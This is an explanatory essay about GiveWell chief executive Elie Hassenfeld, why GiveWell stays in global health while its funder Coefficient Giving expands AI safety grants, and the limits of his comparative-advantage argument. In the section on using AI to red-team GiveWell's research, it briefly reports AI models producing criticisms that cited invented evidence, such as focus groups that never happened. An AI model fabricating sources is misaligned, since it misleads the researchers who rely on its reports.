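# Elie Hassenfeld on why GiveWell works on global health and leaves AI risk to others

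## Who Elie Hassenfeld is and what he has said about AI

Elie Hassenfeld is the co-founder and chief executive of GiveWell, a US nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, mainly in global health, and recommends them to donors. He has worked there full time since August 2007. Since then, much of the movement that grew up around GiveWell's way of thinking has turned to the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. His co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, did too. He ran a funder that pays for AI safety work and, according to Wikipedia's *Holden Karnofsky*, joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. Hassenfeld kept working on global health, including malaria nets and vaccines. He has said little in public about AI risk, but in his best-known remark on it he treats the concern as real.

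### From a hedge fund to GiveWell

Hassenfeld graduated from Columbia University in 2004 with a degree in religion, according to his biography on the podcast Clearer Thinking, and then spent a few years at the hedge fund Bridgewater. In 2006 he and some friends pooled money to give away and looked for the charities where it would do the most good. They split up the causes, and Hassenfeld took clean water in Africa, but the information they needed was hard to find. "Almost no one was asking these questions," he recalls in Ezra's Bookshelf's *The Simplest Way to Save Lives With Your Money* (2025), a notice of his interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. He and Karnofsky founded GiveWell in 2007 to pursue those questions.

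Hassenfeld described GiveWell's early days in *Q&A with Elie Hassenfeld* (2020), Nathan Labenz's interview with him for the conference EA Global. He said that neither founder knew anything about charity or international development, so they started where data was easiest to get, with programmes whose effects came fairly soon and were fairly easy to count. By this account, global health was a field where two outsiders could check their answers. He did not describe ranking all the world's problems and finding that global health came first.

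According to the same page, in 2020 he also chaired the Global Health and Development Fund at EA Funds, which pools donations from people in the movement. That year he helped set the strategy of Open Philanthropy, the funder that grew inside GiveWell and became independent in June 2017. So nearly three years after the split, Hassenfeld was still involved in an organisation that was funding AI safety research.

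### What GiveWell produces

GiveWell is best known for its list of top charities, currently four programmes that it is highly confident have a high impact. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets, and Malaria Consortium gives children preventive medicine in the malaria season. Helen Keller Intl supplies vitamin A, and New Incentives pays small sums to caregivers in northern Nigeria who bring children for vaccination. GiveWell also makes and recommends grants well outside the list. One recent grant of $271,445 funded a study of how cuts in US aid were affecting vaccine delivery in three countries. GiveWell publishes both the reasoning behind its grants and reviews of what it got wrong.

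GiveWell raised $616 million in the year to January 2026, 49% more than the year before, and directed $427 million to work in 32 countries (GiveWell, 2026). It estimates that the money will save 86,000 lives, counting only grants whose main purpose was to reduce deaths. It expects to direct about $1 billion in 2026, much of it from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

GiveWell chooses among programmes by cost-effectiveness, the good done per dollar. Its researchers estimate what a programme costs for each person it reaches, then how much it changes deaths, illness or income. To compare a life saved with a rise in income, they need an exchange rate, which GiveWell calls a moral weight. Hassenfeld told Labenz that there were no right answers in setting these weights. At first GiveWell used the median of its staff's views, an approach he called "obviously problematic". In 2019 it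 paid for a survey that asked people who benefit from such programmes what they valued.

Finally, GiveWell compares the result with the good that a dollar does when a charity simply gives it to a very poor household. A programme at 10x does ten times as much good per dollar. On its podcast, GiveWell (2026) estimated its most recent vitamin A grant at 25x. To get funding, a programme must reach a minimum multiple, called the bar, which Hassenfeld gave as 10x in 2023. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that GiveWell cut the bar from 8x to 6x in 2026. Hassenfeld told donors at a GiveWell briefing in December 2021 that its recommendations averted a death for about $5,000, which gives a rough idea of what such bars mean in lives. He expected that cost to rise and was glad, because it would mean that the cheapest ways of saving a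 life were running out.

These figures are less exact than they look. In *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a GiveWell webinar that Hassenfeld hosted, the programme director Alex Cohen reviewed an early grant of $17 million to New Incentives. GiveWell had predicted that the grant would avert about 4,000 deaths and now thinks it averted about 8,000, mostly because the cost per child was half the forecast. That lowers the estimated cost of averting a death from roughly $4,250 to $2,100. Another grant, for chlorine dispensers beside water points, did worse than predicted, with only about a third as many people using them as GiveWell had expected. Cohen concluded that staff should not treat the 8x bar as precise, because the first New Incentives grant had been close to the bar and refusing it would have been a mistake.

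### Effective altruism, longtermism and AI risk

GiveWell is older than effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Hassenfeld told Labenz that when he started, "there was no community" and nobody else was interested in these questions. The people who later took them up concentrated at first on global poverty, much as GiveWell did. But the question of where a dollar does the most good also applies beyond poverty, and it led some of them to consider farm animals and people who do not exist yet.

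Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. The case for it rests largely on how many future people there could be. If they matter as much as present people, and there could be vastly more of them, then a small cut in the chance of human extinction may be worth more than a large benefit to people alive today. AI risk is the chance that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, so longtermists took an early interest in it. Someone who cares only about people now living could also put AI first if they expect dangerous systems within twenty years.

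Given that distinction, a remark by Hassenfeld about "the long-term future" is not necessarily about AI, and an objection to speculative arguments about distant generations would not by itself be a reason to dismiss a near-term danger.

### The public record

Most of Hassenfeld's many interviews are about how to help very poor people. In the EA Global conversation of March 2020, which is typical, he talked for most of an hour about research plans, alcohol policy, economic growth and hiring. Near the end, Labenz asked what he thought of the movement's shift towards more speculative causes. He said he was glad other groups were working on them, and named the long-term future, animal welfare and building the movement, but not AI. The closest he came to mentioning AI was saying how much he enjoyed hearing the philosopher Toby Ord discuss his new book, *The Precipice*, on the 80,000 Hours podcast.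 The book is about threats to humanity's survival, and Ord rates AI as the largest of them.

In March 2022 he went on Clearer Thinking to discuss how to assess charities and why programmes fail. In January 2023 Matthew Yglesias interviewed him for the newsletter Slow Boring. Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell funds, published a notice titled *A conversation with GiveWell’s Elie Hassenfeld*. It describes a conversation about the past and future of effective giving, in which one of his examples was a programme to treat syphilis in pregnancy.

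The next interview, *Elie Hassenfeld on two big-picture critiques of GiveWell’s approach* (Wiblin and Harris, June 2023), discusses the criticisms that GiveWell should measure happiness directly and that it should try to speed up economic growth. Both concern how best to help people in poor countries now, so the interview is an odd source for Hassenfeld's view of longtermism, although people often cite it for that. The chapter titles mention neither AI nor longtermism, but either could still have come up briefly in a conversation of nearly three hours.

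He appeared on the economics podcast EconTalk that October. In December, GiveWell held an evening for donors in New York, where he shared the stage with Yglesias (GiveWell, 2023). Five days later, it held another in San Francisco with Neil Buddy Shah, the head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who had joined GiveWell as managing director in 2020.

Hassenfeld's most direct statement on AI appeared in WIRED in March 2024. In a short exchange, he called AI a real concern and appealed to a division of labour in which some people work on it and others, like GiveWell, work on something else. This and the 2020 answer make up most of the known record of his views on AI, so the evidence is limited. Both statements also date from a time when AI systems could do far less than they can now.

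Aid cuts became the main topic in 2025, when the US government froze billions of dollars of foreign assistance. Hassenfeld was a guest that year on the investing podcast Rational Reminder. In December he moderated *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid* (2025), a GiveWell webinar on the effects of the cuts, and then appeared on *The Ezra Klein Show*. GiveWell's newsletter summarizes that episode as covering transparency, the aid cuts, a recent visit to Malawi, and how to weigh lives saved against income gained. On GiveWell's own podcast he mostly interviews colleagues about individual grants, such as one for treating clubfoot.

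At the June 2026 webinar, someone asked him what long-run success would look like for GiveWell. He said that roughly 4 million children die preventable deaths each year, more than 10,000 a day, and that he hoped to reduce that number as much as he could. AI came up as a research tool during the webinar, but nobody mentioned AI risk or longtermism.

### AI as a tool in GiveWell's research

Lately, Hassenfeld and his staff have mostly discussed AI in these practical terms. He told the webinar audience that in the short term AI tools had let GiveWell's staff do things they could not do before or could not do as fast. Cohen gave two examples. His team used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help compare children born just before a bed net campaign in the Democratic Republic of Congo with children born just after one. GiveWell already had the data but had lacked the staff time to do this.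 AI also made it feasible to work through a large batch of interviews about what goes wrong in net campaigns, which revealed favouritism, some fraud, and nets that people had used to build log rafts.

*What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (GiveWell, 2025) describes an attempt, between May and September 2025, to have AI models find weaknesses in GiveWell's work on six kinds of programme. One model first wrote a survey of the academic literature. Staff then gave a second model the survey and GiveWell's own reports, and told it to produce 20 to 30 criticisms, check whether each was new, judge how much it would matter, and keep the best 15. Researchers read the results. The process took about 75 minutes of human time per report.

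About 15% of the criticisms were useful. One of the better ones pointed out that clinics weigh malnourished children on admission, when they are at their worst, and again on discharge. Some would have gained weight without treatment, and GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate of what treatment achieves. Other criticisms included invented evidence. One raised a reasonable worry that free chlorine might discourage officials from building piped water systems, but cited focus groups that never took place. The models rarely raised anything new about bed nets, which GiveWell has studied for many years. By December 2025, staff had the informal impression that the useful share had risen to around 30%, but they still did not expect the method to change grant decisions much.

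In June 2026, Cohen said AI models had become much better at spotting flaws worth investigating. In a podcast episode that he and Hassenfeld recorded in August, GiveWell reported more limited success with AI critiques. It reported better results from a human-supervised system that catches errors in its cost-effectiveness models and saves staff some tedious checking. Both accounts may be true, since the models could have improved a lot and still take up researchers' time with mostly unhelpful critiques.

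In the 2025 test, the AI suggested using blood tests to check whether parents give children the second and third doses of preventive malaria medicine at home. GiveWell is now paying for such tests in Burkina Faso. It does not credit the AI with the idea, and when the AI suggested it, a team of GiveWell researchers was examining how the same programme monitors its results.

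## The separation from Open Philanthropy and where the money goes

### GiveWell Labs and the 2017 separation

In 2011 GiveWell set up a division called GiveWell Labs, which could consider any kind of giving in any field without applying GiveWell's strict criteria for top charities. Its partner was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures paid most of the division's running costs and funded most of the grants it proposed. In 2014 the partners renamed the division the Open Philanthropy Project, but it stayed inside GiveWell.

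GiveWell wrote for many individual donors, while Open Philanthropy advised a few very rich ones. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, described how much their methods had also diverged. Open Philanthropy had stopped emphasizing proven, scalable charities and looked instead for important, neglected and tractable causes. It often backed a project for what it might achieve if it went well, and accepted that others would dispute its judgment. By 2016 most staff worked almost entirely on either GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wrote that if the two groups had met for the first time in 2017, they would not have chosen to merge.

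The separation took effect on 1 June 2017. By GiveWell's account, a new company called Open Philanthropy Project LLC bought the assets for $2.65 million. Tuna, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld expected to have roles at the buyer, so four other members of GiveWell's board handled the sale. Fifteen employees, including Karnofsky, left GiveWell for the new company. Hassenfeld had shared the post of executive director with Karnofsky and now held it alone.

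The founders chose a limited liability company over a private foundation, giving up a tax deduction on running costs, so that staff would be free to spend time on investments in companies and on groups without charitable status. Karnofsky's examples were an earlier investment in plant-based meat, support for housing advocates, and possible future backing for district attorney candidates who favoured criminal justice reform.

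The two organisations still shared an office. About nine GiveWell employees besides Hassenfeld continued to do some work for Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky and Tuna stayed on GiveWell's board. Hassenfeld joined the new company's five-member Board of Managers and planned to keep spending 10–20% of his time on Open Philanthropy's work, as he had for the previous few years.

### Whether they split over AI

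In their 2017 announcements of the separation, GiveWell and Karnofsky wrote about brands and focus, and neither mentioned AI. Karnofsky said that people who knew GiveWell's work misunderstood what sort of grants Open Philanthropy wanted to make. He also worried that Open Philanthropy's more debatable projects would damage GiveWell's reputation as thorough and relatively uncontroversial. The announcements give little support to the idea that the co-founders parted over AI, even though Hassenfeld stayed with global health and Karnofsky ended up at an AI company.

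GiveWell seems more likely to have been separating from a whole style of giving, in which AI was one cause among several, than from AI work in particular. Hassenfeld was still involved with Open Philanthropy in 2020, which would be odd if the two sides had quarrelled over its causes. However, AI safety may well have been among the debatable projects, and organisations do not always publish all their reasons.

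The dates of Karnofsky's career also fit poorly with a split over AI. He left GiveWell's staff in 2017 to run Open Philanthropy, which funded many causes. He stayed there until April 2024 and joined Anthropic the following year.

### The present relationship

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the new name reflects its growing work with donors other than Good Ventures, and those donors provided more than $200 million of its giving that year.

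GiveWell and Coefficient Giving now have separate finances, staff and governing bodies, and each decides how to spend its own money, but they still share two leaders. GiveWell (2017), last updated in December 2025, lists Hassenfeld as a member of Coefficient Giving's Board of Managers and Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, as a member of GiveWell's board. So Hassenfeld helps to govern one of the main funders of AI safety. This suggests that he does not think the whole field is a waste of money, though it does not show what he thinks of particular AI grants.

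GiveWell lets Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures pay no more than 20% of its operating expenses, the same cap it applies to every donor. Coefficient Giving is currently far below that cap. It paid about $40,000 of GiveWell's $23 million in operating expenses in 2025, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*. The cap covers costs such as salaries and offices, but it doesn't limit how much of GiveWell's grantmaking one funder can pay for. GiveWell depends on Coefficient Giving far more for grantmaking than for operating expenses.

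### Cuts, then a surge

In November 2021 GiveWell expected to grow quickly and hoped to influence $1 billion of giving in 2025. Its largest donor, Open Philanthropy, tentatively planned to give $250 million in 2023, according to *GiveWell fundraising up 17% in 2024, driven overwhelmingly by returning donors*, but eventually committed $300 million over three years. GiveWell told its supporters that this was less than it had received in 2021 or 2022, and that it would need strong growth in other donations to make up the difference.

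GiveWell got that growth, though later than it had hoped. Of the $616 million it raised in the year to January 2026, individual donors and family foundations gave $516 million, 68% more than the year before. Thirty-nine donors who each gave at least $1 million together supplied about $360 million. Coefficient Giving's $100 million made up 16% of the total, down from about a quarter in 2024.

Since then GiveWell has become dependent on Coefficient Giving again, on a much larger scale. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million for 2026, which GiveWell described as a little over 10% of the funder's expected giving for the year. In July 2026 it raised that to $1 billion. On 30 November it added $3.5 billion, with $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s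 Recommendations for 2027–2028*). The total for 2026 to 2028 is $4.5 billion. GiveWell had directed a little more than $3.5 billion in its entire history, according to a page it updated in October 2026 (GiveWell, 2019).

If other donors give as much in 2026 as they did in 2025, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion will be about two-thirds of the money committed to GiveWell and its recommendations this year. GiveWell will also have more control over some of it. Until now Coefficient Giving has generally paid charities directly on GiveWell's advice and could refuse a grant, but it will give the $2 billion for malaria to GiveWell, which will make those grants itself.

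Such large commitments may not last. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving called the July increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state" and warned that the future money it was counting on might never arrive. Four months later, it promised far more. Since its plans can change that quickly, it could also scale them back, as it did in 2023.

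GiveWell has some protection because it aims to start each year with enough money for that year's grants, and it began 2025 with $413 million. Hassenfeld does not seem to have said much in public about relying on one funder. Meanwhile, GiveWell is expanding in ways that require the larger sums. Its research team has grown from 38 to 79 people in two years, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), and it is looking for much bigger grants than before. GiveWell promised to tell donors if it comes to think their money would do more good elsewhere.

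### AI safety and global health compared

Coefficient Giving more than doubled its AI safety commitments in 2025 and expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The table compares these with its commitments to GiveWell's recommendations.

| Year | AI safety | GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $100 million |
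| 2025 | $351 million | $100 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) | $1 billion |

The comparison is inexact. The AI figures cover technical safety research, security and building up the field, so they may omit some AI policy grants. The GiveWell figures omit the global health grants that Coefficient Giving chooses itself. The 2026 figures are also at different stages. Most of the $1 billion had not yet become grants by 30 November. Coefficient Giving had by then funded 30 grants on GiveWell's recommendation, worth $373.4 million, which is slightly more than it committed to AI safety in August alone.

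Still, the table gives a fair idea of the trend. In 2025 AI safety funding doubled and pulled well ahead of GiveWell's allocation, which stayed flat. In 2026 both have grown enormously, but GiveWell's allocation has grown faster. Global health also has the largest single grant, the $276 million that Coefficient Giving announced in August for the Against Malaria Foundation's net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of Congo, including $64 million from GiveWell. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million, for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution.

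So AI safety has not pushed global health out. It is harder to say whether global health would have received even more without it. The two compete in principle, since Good Ventures could spend any given dollar on either, but they may not be competing much at the moment. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that staff time was the main limit on that work. If so, cutting GiveWell's allocation would do little for AI safety now, although money withheld from AI safety could still buy bed nets.

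Coefficient Giving also explained the July increase by comparing GiveWell's programmes with the other global health grants it funds. It tries to set its bar so that the last dollar does about as much good in either place. In July it halved that bar, so a health programme now qualifies if it saves a year of healthy life for about $100. By Coefficient Giving's rough conversion, this equals 4.5x in GiveWell's units. GiveWell's own bar was 6x, which suggested that GiveWell's weakest grants were still better than Coefficient Giving's weakest, and that more money should move to GiveWell. This method does not compare global health grants with AI safety grants.

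Beliefs about AI did affect the decision in another way. Coefficient Giving thinks that advanced AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that global health needs less charity later. The sooner that might happen, the stronger the case for spending global health money now. This was only a secondary reason for the July increase, but it means a funder worried about AI risk can give more to GiveWell because it expects rapid AI progress.

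### Money from AI companies

The main reason for the surge is that Coefficient Giving expects much more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and others. If other donors soon fund similar programmes, the cheapest ways of saving lives will have plenty of money, so a dollar does more good if it is given before then. Charities also need time to hire and expand.

For the other donors, Reid links to Nan Ransohoff's essay on new fortunes from AI, *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). Ransohoff expects hundreds of billions of dollars for charity, chiefly from two companies. The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion in May 2026, and Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* cites Ransohoff's suggestion that AI wealth could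 add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropic spending. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, was valued at $1.5 trillion, and has pledged 5% of its shares.

The new donors Coefficient Giving expects seem to owe much of their wealth to AI companies. In July it said that much of the future funding depended on "some extremely volatile assets". It did not name the assets, but shares in AI companies are the most likely candidates.

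Some of these people have known GiveWell for a long time. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was a physics graduate student at Princeton when he found GiveWell in 2008 through a link on an economics blog. In *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*, which Hassenfeld and Karnofsky had asked him to write, Amodei (2010) told GiveWell's readers how he had decided where to give $10,000. He chose VillageReach, which worked on getting vaccines to children, over a tuberculosis programme. He called GiveWell "the single most useful resource" he had found for such decisions. VillageReach still receives money on GiveWell's advice, including a recent $13.7 million grant for vaccination in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

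IHP's *The new global health philanthropists are in a hurry to do good* (2026) describes GiveWell and Coefficient Giving as two of the main channels through which effective altruists give, a group that includes many of the people about to become rich from AI. It also reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has called global health a growing focus for the company. GiveWell expects "substantial new philanthropic resources" and wants to be ready for them.

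Coefficient Giving also sometimes invests in for-profit companies working on AI safety or biosecurity. In October 2026 it decided to give any shares it receives from these investments directly to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, the aim is to keep the funder's AI policy work independent of the companies it supports. The charity does not expect any cash from this for some time.

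The windfall may also be smaller than people hope. In Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), a philanthropy adviser recalls similar excitement about the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott, and predicts that AI money will change less than people think. A critic of large-scale philanthropy quoted in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* thinks the forecast could be far too high or far too low.

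This complicates Hassenfeld's appeal to a division of labour. The research may divide neatly, with GiveWell's staff working on malaria and other people on AI, but one funder pays for both. GiveWell's future budget may also depend partly on the share prices of companies whose products worry AI safety researchers. If AI shares fell sharply, global health and AI safety could both lose funding at once.

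### The charge that effective altruism funds itself

A week before the $3.5 billion announcement, the socialist magazine Jacobin published Jacob Davis's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), which accuses the movement of advertising malaria nets while paying for a comfortable subculture of its own researchers and activists. Davis's main figures come from Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants, which totaled roughly $840 million. Nearly $490 million of that went to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development.

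The complaint about priorities is fair for that funder in that year, when long-term risk received more than three times as much as global health. But Davis treats the funder as representing the whole movement, which leaves out most of GiveWell's donors. GiveWell directed $427 million in roughly the same year, and only $128 million of it came from Coefficient Giving. Adding the other $299 million to Davis's $150 million brings global health to about $450 million, not far below the $490 million for long-term risk. This sum is rough, since it ignores other funders on both sides and includes many GiveWell donors who may not consider themselves effective altruists.

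The word "increasingly" was also out of date by the time the article came out. It was accurate for 2025, but Coefficient Giving had already raised GiveWell's allocation for 2026 to $1 billion.

Davis also objects to who receives the AI safety money, which these totals do not address. Much of it pays for researchers, fellowships and think tanks, often within a fairly small community, and Coefficient Giving openly encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries to compete for talent. But any research field spends much of its money on researchers. The charge of self-dealing is much stronger if the work is useless, and Davis argues that it nearly is, because nobody has a sound technical plan for making AI safe. The lack of a plan could equally be a reason to fund more research. Davis also cites Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation as proof that AI safety is not short of money. But the valuation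 mostly reflects what investors expect to earn from selling AI, and Davis observes in the same article that most effective altruists see building more capable AI as directly opposed to making it safe.

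## The argument from comparative advantage

Both times AI risk, or something close to it, came up, Hassenfeld appealed to a division of labour. This is a claim about who should do which job, so he could hold it and still believe that AI risk is the more important problem.

### What he said in 2020 and 2024

In *Q&A with Elie Hassenfeld*, Labenz asked what Hassenfeld thought of effective altruism's shift towards more speculative causes and how it had affected GiveWell. Hassenfeld called humanity's long-term future, animal welfare and building the movement "all exceptionally valuable". He was glad that other groups worked on them, because this let GiveWell concentrate on the area where it could do the most, given its position, its culture and its "comparative advantage". For example, he said GiveWell was not thinking about farm animals because others already were, and "we don't think we have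 that much to add."

Hassenfeld said the wider effective altruism community had been very good for GiveWell and that he was proud to belong to it. He did not treat its turn towards longtermism as a loss. When Labenz asked what people at the conference got wrong, Hassenfeld worried that effective altruists underrate staff at global health organisations because those staff don't talk about priors and expected value. He also thought people sometimes started new projects without noticing that others were already doing the work, but he didn't complain about the attendees' priorities.

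Four years later, Virginia Heffernan interviewed him for WIRED and raised AI directly. He said powerful AI "should raise real concerns for everyone", himself included. He was glad that able people were working on it, and thought he could contribute by helping people who are suffering now.

Hassenfeld was speaking mainly for GiveWell in 2020 and for himself in 2024. He does not seem to have said either time how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is, or how much work by others would be enough.

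### An example with two teams

Hassenfeld's reasoning is that GiveWell should keep working on global health because each organisation should work where it adds the most good, GiveWell's skills and culture suit global health, and other people are covering AI risk.

Comparative advantage is easy to confuse with being good at something. Suppose two research teams can each spend a year looking for good grants in either health or AI safety.

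| | Health grants found in a year | AI safety grants found in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 10 | 5 |
| Team B | 2 | 4 |

Team A is better at finding both kinds of grants. But it gives up two health grants for each AI grant it finds, while Team B gives up only half a health grant. So if one team is to work on AI safety, it should be Team B. With Team A on health and Team B on AI, they find 10 health grants and 4 AI grants. If they swap, they find one more AI grant but eight fewer health grants.

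The right choice also depends on how much good each kind of grant does. If an AI grant does as much good as a health grant, the teams should divide the work as above. If it does more than twice as much, Team A should move to AI as well, since its 5 AI grants would then do more good than its 10 health grants. So anyone who uses comparative advantage to keep Team A on health assumes that AI grants don't do much more good than health grants.

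That assumption is more plausible if plenty of people already work on AI safety. Funders tend to take the best opportunities first, so the hundredth AI grant probably does less good than the first.

### High stakes and a poor fit

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. If they are right, an AI grant that slightly lowers the chance of human extinction could do as much good as thousands of health grants. Team A should then switch to AI safety even if it is quite bad at it. A strong longtermist can agree that each organisation should work where it adds the most good, but conclude that GiveWell would probably add more by working on something other than malaria.

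Alexander Berger offered one reply in 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing* (2021), where he made the case for the global health and wellbeing work he ran at Open Philanthropy. He was very sympathetic to the idea that most of what matters lies in the far future, but much less sure that it should guide what people do, because their ability to predict and influence the far future may be very limited. He was also reluctant to bet everything on longtermism because he preferred to rely on several fairly good arguments rather than one long calculation.

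Berger also thought longtermists paid too little attention to the chance that their work does harm. He mentioned the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the movement's biggest effects, through its worry about AI, was to help bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up AI progress, though Berger did not say that Nielsen was right. If well-meant work on AI can backfire, a team that doesn't know the field might not only find fewer good grants but also make a catastrophe more likely, and the higher the stakes, the more that would matter. I think this is a better defence of GiveWell's position than its skill at health research, though Hassenfeld has not made it.

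### Whether GiveWell's skills would transfer

GiveWell staff built Open Philanthropy, so their skills did transfer. Berger volunteered at GiveWell as a student, adding footnotes to its website, and then became an early employee, reviewing the evidence on charities. He is now chief executive of Coefficient Giving, where he oversees one of the largest AI safety budgets in the world. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that he was at first a bit sceptical of the organisation's interest in AI risk.

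Hassenfeld also thinks GiveWell's abilities can change. In GiveWell's *Staff members’ personal donations for giving season 2021* (2021), he wrote that when he finds an opportunity that might beat GiveWell's recommendations, he tries to change GiveWell so that it can assess and recommend that opportunity. GiveWell has since expanded into new areas, such as medical oxygen and shortages of essential medicines at clinics, but these are still within global health.

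Most of the people who built Open Philanthropy left GiveWell in 2017, and they took years to learn their new fields. GiveWell would also give up far more by switching to AI risk today than it would have in 2011, when it had a handful of staff and moved little money. In 2020 Hassenfeld called research time GiveWell's scarcest resource and said a shortage of senior researchers was the main thing slowing its move into new areas. Many of its donors came to fund malaria nets and vaccines, and would probably not follow it into AI safety.

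GiveWell's focus on global health also helps Coefficient Giving, which does work on AI. One reason Coefficient Giving gave for its $1 billion commitment was that relying on a trusted partner lets it expand quickly with little extra administration. If GiveWell moved its researchers to AI, Coefficient Giving would have to find other people to choose those health grants.

### Whether others have AI risk covered

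Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget has grown so fast that, in terms of money alone, this premise is much stronger than it was in 2020. But the number of good projects may have grown too, so a lot may still be left undone. In 2021 Berger said that Open Philanthropy's longtermist team was spending well below its budget because it did not know where to put the money. In 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky listed 39 projects he wanted to see happen. He thought people had not noticed how much concrete, well-defined work there now was.

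Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a possible further $40 billion a year for philanthropy depends on two share listings. If that money never arrived, the case for GiveWell staying out of AI risk would be weaker.

Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and that others should take the lead on AI risk. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes one close tie, Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei. But if Williams is right, GiveWell would be an odd replacement, since Karnofsky co-founded it and Coefficient Giving is its largest funder.

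The premise that others have the problem covered could equally be applied to global health, which gets far more people and money than AI safety. Berger made a similar point about careers. He thought longtermism needed effective altruists more than global health did, because it depended heavily on them, while global health already had billions of dollars and large professional communities. GiveWell's best answer is that, despite all this spending, some cheap ways of saving lives still lack funding, and US aid cuts have added to them. That is a good answer, but it depends on what the next grant would achieve, which can't be inferred for either cause from the number of people already in the field.

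### Where a donor's next dollar should go

A donor could accept Hassenfeld's whole argument and still give everything to AI safety, because the argument is about where a team should work. A team that changed fields would partly waste its skills, habits and contacts, but a donor can move money from malaria nets to AI research without that loss. A malaria researcher, for example, may be right to stay in malaria research and still give to something else.

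Some of GiveWell's staff do roughly this. Teryn Mattox, its research director, gives mostly to farm animal charities and is comfortable with that because Mattox spends so much time at work on global poverty. GiveWell's *Staff Members’ Personal Donations for Giving Season 2024* (2024) describes a recruiter who planned a small gift to METR, which tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, and expected to direct most future giving to AI safety. According to *Staff Members’ Personal Donations for Giving Season 2025* (2025), a chief of staff gave about 20% of their donations to groups trying to make AI less risky and the rest to animal charities.

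Hassenfeld's personal donations also span more than one cause, though they don't include AI. In GiveWell's *Staff members’ personal donations for giving season 2023* (2023), he planned to give 20% to animal welfare, his first substantial gift to that cause. He knew little about the field, so he asked Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme, for advice and followed it. In 2024 and 2025 he planned to give 80% to GiveWell's All Grants Fund, 10% to The Humane League, an animal charity, and 10% to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households.

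The absence of AI from that list is only weak evidence about Hassenfeld's views, because he doesn't explain it and doesn't give purely by estimated impact. In GiveWell's *Staff members’ personal donations for giving season 2022* (2022), he reported that 20% of his donations went to GiveDirectly, though he said the money would do about ten times as much good through GiveWell's funds. He valued GiveDirectly's simplicity and had found it useful for explaining global poverty to people. Still, his animal welfare gifts show that he does not think a donor must stay in the field where they work.

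Before Hassenfeld's 2020 interview, Gertler's *AMA* invited members of the Effective Altruism Forum to submit questions. One member asked what Hassenfeld tells donors who wonder whether their money would do more good for the long-term future or for animals. In the published transcript, Labenz asks about the movement's change of direction but not about donors.

Berger's case for global health fills some of this gap. He told 80,000 Hours that its main attraction is that a donor can save many lives at low cost, see whether the work is succeeding, and improve it along the way. He also thought the case for longtermism was stronger for careers than for money, because global health had many more places that could use large sums well. This is nearly the reverse of Hassenfeld's division of labour, since it gives donors a reason to choose global health and talented people a reason to consider AI. But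 Berger added that a career is long, ideas about the best longtermist jobs change quickly, and people burn out in work they don't enjoy.

His point about money is weaker now that AI safety has more projects to fund. GiveWell also lowered its bar for global health grants this year, so a grant that just qualifies now does about a quarter less good per dollar than one that just qualified before. GiveWell says it still has more good uses for money than it expects to be able to fund.

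Donors may also have a practical reason to prefer GiveWell. The only skill donors need is in choosing where to give, and GiveWell publishes its reasoning in unusual detail. Berger still recommends it to individual donors on those grounds, according to Coefficient Giving, and has given more to GiveWell and its recommendations than to anything else. But donors can rely on others' expertise in AI safety too, much as Hassenfeld relied on Bollard's.

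### People suffering now

In the WIRED interview, Hassenfeld contrasted work on AI with helping people who are suffering now. He presumably meant people alive today, as opposed to future generations, because much of what GiveWell funds helps people before they suffer. A child who gets a malaria net or a vaccine is usually healthy at the time, and the net or vaccine is meant to prevent an illness that may come months or years later.

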